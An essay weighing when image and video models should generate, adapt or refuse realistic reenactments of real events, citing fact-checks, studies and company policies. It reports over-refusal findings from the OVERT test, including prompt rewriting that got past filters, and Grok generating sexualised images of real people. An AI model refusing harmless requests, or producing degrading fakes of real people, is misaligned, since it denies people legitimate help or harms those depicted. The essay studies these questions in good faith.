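The nearest thing to a measurement is *OVERT*, a 2025 test by Ziheng Cheng and colleagues. It gives image models 4,600 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, written largely by AI. *OVERT* found unnecessary refusals in many of the models and subjects tested. But it groups its prompts by the type of harm they resemble, such as violence or self-harm, and was not designed to test history or education. It also predates the image generators that OpenAI and Google released in 2026.

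A test for reenactments could use pairs of similar requests. One request might be for a picture of police attacking marchers in Selma in 1965, which photographers recorded, and the other for a picture of police attacking voters in Atlanta last week, which did not happen. A system that made both would be too permissive, and one that refused both would be useless for teaching. Testers would also have to check the Selma picture, because a system might agree to make it but leave out the police.

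## When should a model generate, adapt or refuse?

A model asked for a realistic scene can generate it, adapt it by changing something such as the style or the people shown, or refuse. Police attacking marchers in Selma in 1965 is easy to tell apart from police attacking voters in Atlanta last week, because only the first happened. Many requests are harder to judge, and people who have thought carefully about them disagree, largely over who should decide.

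### Users decide and answer for misuse

Jang (2025), in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, explained why OpenAI loosened its rules for ChatGPT's image generator. Jang argues that harmful pictures get into the news, while hardly anyone misses the good pictures that a system refused to make. Jang thinks companies therefore worry too much about hypothetical worst cases and too little about small benefits, such as a joke between friends. After each launch, users also found good uses that OpenAI's staff had not imagined. OpenAI took a similar view of conversation in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which states that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion" unless the model causes significant harm.

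The person a picture harms is usually not the person who asked for it, and punishing the user comes too late to prevent the harm. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, investigated a fake Sora clip of a soldier scolding a police officer for arresting people over their words. After Full Fact contacted OpenAI, the company banned the clip's creator but not the people who had reshared it.

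A defender of Jang's position could answer that nobody expects a camera maker to approve photographs in advance, and that a company can still refuse the few requests where it can foresee serious harm. Jang did accept some limits, including stricter rules for minors and an opt-out list for anyone the model can depict. But the company still has to decide which harms are foreseeable, so it is still partly the arbiter Jang didn't want it to be.

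### The person depicted decides

Performers who want rights over their own likeness, and families like the Kings, would give the decision to the person in the picture. That person has to live with the result and knows better than a stranger what would hurt. Sam Gregory, who led the human rights group WITNESS, supports part of this view. In *Sora is here. The window to save visual truth is closing*, he called for laws that require consent for commercial uses of a likeness but protect satire and parody. He also wanted everyone to have tools that alert them when someone uses their likeness online.

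Private people have the most to gain from protection that doesn't depend on opting out. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) studied sexualised images of real people that users of the social media platform X obtained from its chatbot, Grok. Private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets, and few of them would have thought to put their names on an opt-out list.

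A general rule requiring the consent of the people depicted would let a corrupt minister block a reconstruction of the corruption. Scenes of public events also contain many people, who may disagree about whether to allow a reenactment. Supporters of the rule usually respond by exempting satire, news and history. These exemptions would stop the minister from blocking the reconstruction, but they cover most of the reenactments anyone would want to make, so the rule offers little guidance outside private life.

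### Anything is acceptable if the maker discloses it

A third group would let people make what they like as long as viewers know what they are watching. Starling Lab comes close to this position when it compares a good label to the nutrition information on food, which most shoppers only glance at but anyone can read in detail. It imagines a coloured icon on YouTube that shows where a video falls between documented reality and open invention, with its sources one click away. The appeal is that neither a company nor a government has to decide which depictions are tasteful or true.

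But some harms don't depend on deceiving anyone. The clip of King making monkey noises is just as degrading with a label. Labels also fail to convince some viewers that a video is fake. Gregory describes a generated video of a fictional protester confessing to violence, and people who shared it believed it despite its AI labels.

Starling Lab itself accepts that disclosure isn't always enough. It reports a proposal by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, to mark real footage when it is recorded, because he expects labels on fakes to fail as the fakes improve. Marking real footage would help someone who films a police beating, but not someone humiliated by a labelled fake.

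### No synthetic image should pass as a record

Archivists, historians and human rights groups worry about how fakes affect real pictures. Axios' *The fight to keep documentaries real* (2024) reports that Rachel Antell, a founder of the Archival Producers Alliance, was working on a documentary in 2023 when its makers showed her AI images they planned to use beside real archive photographs. The alliance later wrote in its open letter that "the commingling of real and unreal taints all of it".

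German memorials and archives made the same argument in January 2026 about invented scenes of concentration camps, such as crying children behind barbed wire. Their open letter, Arolsen Archives' *Consistent action against AI-generated Holocaust distortions on social media platforms*, warned that such pictures lead people to question authentic documents. The signatories want platforms to label all AI-generated content and to stop paying accounts that post these scenes.

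There is some evidence for the worry. WITNESS's *Submission to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports that people had publicly dismissed as AI about a third of the genuine videos in the group's recent cases. WITNESS mostly sees disputed videos, so the share among all real videos must be far lower. But disputed videos are often the ones that matter most. Gregory recalls human rights groups asking WITNESS to confirm evidence of atrocities before anyone had challenged it.

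WITNESS and the memorials object to invented scenes that people could mistake for evidence, but they don't want to ban generated history. The memorials say AI can be useful in teaching, and WITNESS warns platforms against removing too much and against treating everything made with AI as fake.

That line is hard to draw because the same picture can fool one viewer and not another. Film-makers have also crossed it for decades, as Oliver Stone did in *JFK*. The alliance's directors responded on PBS that the problem is old, but the risk is greater now because generating a scene takes so little time and money. The rule is also less restrictive than it first sounds, because people can still depict anything in a drawing or an animation.

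### Do labels stay with the picture?

The case for disclosure depends on viewers seeing the notice. On 7 January 2026 an immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. That day a parody account posted an overhead picture of the shooting and said in the comments that AI had made it. Malashenko (2026), in *Overhead Still Image Of ICE Agent Opening Fire On Renee Good*, traced the picture to the account through a white watermark, which people had partly or completely cropped out of other copies. One post used the picture to argue that Good had made contact with the officer before he fired, though the picture was no evidence of that. It showed someone with a blondish ponytail, whereas eyewitness videos showed a person with short light hair, and it put yellow lines on a road that had none.

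Some viewers need help even when the notice stays on the video. A Facebook page called Bodycam Stories tells visitors that its clips are fictional, and one of its videos opened with an AI watermark. Lead Stories still published a fact-check, *Video Does NOT Really Show Local Officer Ordering Driver* (2026), explaining that the video was not real. A fact-check doesn't show how many people were fooled, but these cases and the experiments on warnings suggest that disclosure is useful but a poor substitute for other safeguards.

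### Does refusing help if another tool will comply?

Anyone who can't get a fake from ChatGPT can try Grok, or a model on their own computer. If everyone did, refusing would lose a company customers without preventing any fakes. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggests that competition may have influenced OpenAI, because xAI's Grok 3 placed almost no restrictions on images. Jang did not give competition as a reason for the new rules.

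The best evidence on this question comes from sexual deepfakes. Fontana and his colleagues explain that making one used to take four steps: finding a suitable tool, obtaining pictures of the target, generating the fake in private and posting it somewhere else. On X, a user could do all of this by replying to someone's photograph and asking Grok to edit it. Grok gained image editing in December 2025, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that it produced millions of sexualised images of real people in the following weeks. Specialised "nudifier" apps already existed, but many people who wanted such images apparently didn't make them until it became this easy.

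Fontana and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from a study of three forums devoted to these images, which found that a new US rule had not suppressed activity there. But people who join such a forum are already committed. The two findings are consistent if obstacles discourage casual users but do little to stop determined ones.

A model's refusal can prevent fake videos even when other tools would make them. Suppose 100 people ask a model for a fake body camera video of yesterday's shooting, and after it refuses, 70 lose interest and 30 use another tool. The refusal has prevented 70 videos. A government's propaganda office would presumably use another tool. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for reenactments.

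Refusing a history teacher can backfire for the same reason. A teacher with a lesson to prepare is fairly determined and may turn to a tool that adds no watermark, which will make the clip harder to identify as AI-generated if it spreads beyond the classroom. Offering an adapted version gives honest users a reason to keep using a tool that marks its output.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its chatbot Claude to behave, lists several considerations, including how much difference Claude's help would make, how severe the harm is and how many people it affects. Claude should still hesitate over an openly harmful request for information, even if anyone could find that information elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to image models.

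### What refusals cost

In *OVERT*, Cheng and colleagues found that, among the five older image systems they tested, those that blocked more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones that merely sounded dangerous. The correlation was 0.898, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the systems identically. DALL-E 3 refused 88% of harmless prompts related to individual privacy when tested through ChatGPT, but only 7.5% through OpenAI's interface for programmers, so the filters around a model can evidently affect refusals more than the model itself does.

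Cheng and colleagues also tried rewriting prompts so the systems would accept them. This reduced refusals, but the new prompts often lost the original meaning. Adapting a request is therefore useful only if it keeps the part the user cared about.

Refusals can also make it harder to show abuses that were difficult to photograph. An Amnesty International spokesperson defended the organization's generated pictures of the Colombian protests by telling Gizmodo that many of the alleged abuses took place in the dark, after security forces cut off the electricity.

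One way to weigh losses like these against deception is to compare what each use needs from the picture. A lesson needs the right facts, testimony needs the details that the witness remembers, and satire usually needs a recognisable face but not a believable scene. Deception needs a picture that looks like a record. A less realistic style can therefore prevent much of the deception while keeping most of the value for teachers, witnesses and satirists. There are exceptions, such as a parody of television news, which has to look like television news.

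### Factors that should change the answer

| Factor | Favours generating | Favours adapting or refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the event happened | Good sources describe it | It never happened, or nobody knows |
| Living or dead | Everyone shown died long ago | They or their close relatives are alive |
| Private or public | A public figure's public acts | A private person, or someone known only as a victim |
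| Conduct shown | Ordinary | Criminal, cruel or sexual |
| Recency | The facts are settled | People are still acting on the news |
| Format | Openly drawn or staged | News broadcast, body camera or archive photograph |
| Stated use | Helps explain the request | Reveals a plan to deceive |

A model shouldn't decide by adding up the rows, because a single row can be reason enough to refuse. For example, it should refuse to generate a sexual scene of a private person who hasn't agreed to it, whatever is in the other rows.

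A video can misrepresent an event that really happened, so confirming the event does not show that the video is accurate. In June 2025 Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, and senior politicians promoted a widely shared video of the attack. WITNESS examined the video and found signs that it was made with AI. It showed a neat strike on the prison's entrance, but the real attack harmed many civilians.

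Recent events are dangerous to depict because people want pictures before reliable ones exist. Goldin (2026) reported in *Minneapolis shooting prompts spread of misrepresented and fabricated images online* that fabricated images spread widely after Good's death. Some users asked AI to remove the officer's mask from a video, and the model had to invent a face. Tuquero (2026) found in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* that posts then identified the officer as Steve Grove, a gun shop owner in Missouri who said he had never been to Minnesota. Later that month, an altered picture of the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti, also in Minneapolis, appeared on the floor of the US Senate. Channels Television (2026) reported that Senator Dick Durbin's office told AFP its staff hadn't realised the picture had been edited.

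The format probably deserves more weight than it gets, because a model can change it without changing the subject. Lead Stories' *FAKE Bodycam Footage Shows Kidnapped Child Being Rescued At Orlando Airport* (July 2026) examined a three-minute video with only nine seconds of full motion. The rest was a still picture with added shaking and scratches. The video had an imitation of an Axon police camera's timestamp in the corner, cropped where the seconds should have been counting. The timestamp falsely suggests that a police officer filmed the rescue and adds nothing else to the story.

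### Why stated use is weak evidence

A model usually can't check why someone wants a scene, and a person planning to deceive can give the same reason as a teacher. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a realistic picture of ballot fraud, and ten of them want to deceive voters. Suppose also that 300 of the honest users mention a class, and that all ten deceivers do too because they have learned that it works. Then ten of the 310 people who mention a class are deceivers, or 3.2%, compared with 1% of the whole group. In this example, people who mention a class are more likely than average to be deceivers, although most of them are telling the truth.

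Anthropic recommends imagining 1,000 people sending the same message, because a model's answer works more like a policy than a decision about one person. A user's reason may make an innocent reading more plausible even if the model can't check it. A user who lies takes on part of the responsibility for what follows, but that doesn't undo the damage to someone else's reputation.

Users who disclose that they edited footage with AI can't control how others present it. After a gunman ran through a security checkpoint at the White House correspondents' dinner in April 2026, an X user sharpened the blurry footage with AI, which turned one agent's cap into a beanie. He told viewers that the software had "made up some things to fill in the gaps". Others then posted the result as "unedited raw security footage", according to Briceño (2026), in *This isn’t ‘unedited raw security footage’ of the White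 House correspondents’ dinner*. The commentator Benny Johnson's post of the clip got more than two million views, though he later added that AI had enhanced it.

Starling Lab gives an example from the upheaval around Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An AI artist demonstrated an image model by making a "photo-documentary" of an imaginary operation to remove him. The artist wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but the pictures looked like breaking news while people were searching for it.

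A stated purpose is more useful for deciding how to help than whether to help. If a teacher says the lesson is about Roman building, the model can focus on getting the roofs right. But it shouldn't rely on an explanation to justify a picture that would be too dangerous if the explanation were false.

### Six requests

The table shows what each position, in its plain form, would have a model do.

| Request | Users decide | Person depicted decides | Disclosure is enough | No false records |
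|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon landing for a class | Generate | Generate unless an astronaut or heir objects | Generate with a label | Show the real film |
| An unphotographed massacre in period style | Generate | Ask survivors and families | Generate with a label | Change the style |
| A living politician committing an alleged crime | Generate and hold the user responsible | Refuse without consent | Generate, labelled as an allegation | Refuse a realistic version |
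| Yesterday's shooting as body camera video | Generate and ban users who deceive | Refuse without consent | Generate with a label | Refuse |
| King speaking words he did say | Generate | Ask his estate | Generate with a label | Use a recording or another voice |
| An obvious satire of a leader | Generate | Generate if satire is exempt | Generate with a label | Generate |

Jang's concern about real-world harm could turn the first column's answer into a refusal for the politician and the shooting.

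In guidance for WITNESS, anlen and Vazquez Llorente (2023) say that AI should not generate people or events if real footage exists and can be obtained. They were writing about human rights work, where people risk their safety to film abuses, and the rule seems too strict for a classroom. For example, there is plenty of real film of the Moon landing, including the descent filmed through a window of the lander, but nobody filmed the touchdown from outside. A model could link to NASA's film and offer the outside view as a clean animation with the caption "No camera filmed this view". It should avoid imitating the grainy television pictures of 1969, because the imitation would give people who think NASA faked the landing a convincing example of fake footage.

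A black-and-white "photograph" of a village massacre in 1943 could pass for newly discovered evidence, and small errors in it can make the crime look less serious. CBS News (2026) reports that memorial staff have complained about AI images of concentration camp prisoners who look well fed. The model could ask the user for survivors' accounts and draw the scene in a modern style, leaving blank whatever no witness described. anlen and Vazquez Llorente accept pictures of testimony if the maker presents them as artistic expression rather than a literal record. Nobody can consent on behalf of a whole village, but a user who knows the survivors should show them the drawing before publishing it.

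The mayor who allegedly took an envelope of cash is an example of the third request. A model should refuse to show her taking it in a realistic scene, because many viewers would believe the accusation even if the scene were labelled, and the scene could be defamatory. Anthropic tells Claude not to help people make defamatory claims about real people. The model could instead offer a drawing of two unnamed figures showing how bribes for planning permission work, or a timeline that gives the builder's allegation and the mayor's denial equal prominence. If a court had convicted her, a labelled drawing based on the trial record would be reasonable.

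Almost every factor counts against generating body camera video of a shooting that happened yesterday. The people involved may be private individuals, their families are grieving, investigators don't yet know what happened, and the video would look like a real police recording. Switching to a drawing wouldn't be enough, because the facts it would show aren't settled. A map and a timeline of what officials and reporters have confirmed would help someone who wants to understand the event. A drawn reconstruction could become reasonable after a trial or a public inquiry.

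For King, the answer depends on whether a recording survives. If it does, the model should point the user to it, because no generated voice can be better evidence of how he spoke. If only a transcript survives, the pauses and emphasis in a copy of his voice would be made up, as they were for the synthetic Anthony Bourdain in *Roadrunner*. The model could instead put the words on screen over real photographs and use a narrator who doesn't sound like King. anlen and Vazquez Llorente would ask the next of kin before recreating a dead person on screen. That is a good rule for imitating King's voice, but heirs shouldn't be able to use it to stop someone from showing that he gave a speech.

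A video of a president riding into a summit on a warship-sized rubber duck is easy to allow. Even anlen and Vazquez Llorente, who take consent seriously, say that political satire may not require consent. The joke should be visible throughout the video, so that a screenshot or a three-second extract still looks absurd. The picture of Good's shooting came from an account labeled as parody, but nothing in the picture itself was a joke. If the satire imitates a news broadcast, the model could use an invented channel and ridiculous headlines.

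### Two examples of a good reply

Suppose a user pastes in two survivors' statements about the village massacre and asks for a photograph in the style of 1943. A model that adapts the request might answer:

> I've made an ink drawing instead of a 1943-style photograph, because people could mistake a realistic image for evidence. It follows the two survivors' statements you gave me. Neither survivor described the soldiers' faces, so I left them blank. I found no photographs of the massacre, but a local archive may have some. I can change the viewpoint or add a map of the village.

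Another user asks for body camera video of a shooting that happened yesterday. A model that refuses might answer:

> I can't make this video because it would look like police footage and the facts aren't clear yet. I can make a map and a timeline from confirmed reports, with links to eyewitness videos that news organisations have verified.

Both replies make clear what the user isn't getting. Anthropic asks the same of Claude, which doesn't have to give its reasons but shouldn't deliberately provide a weaker version while implying that it is the best it can do. Neither reply accuses the user of planning to deceive anyone or lectures them about misinformation. Most people who ask for the body camera video are probably just curious about what happened, and the timeline may answer their question.
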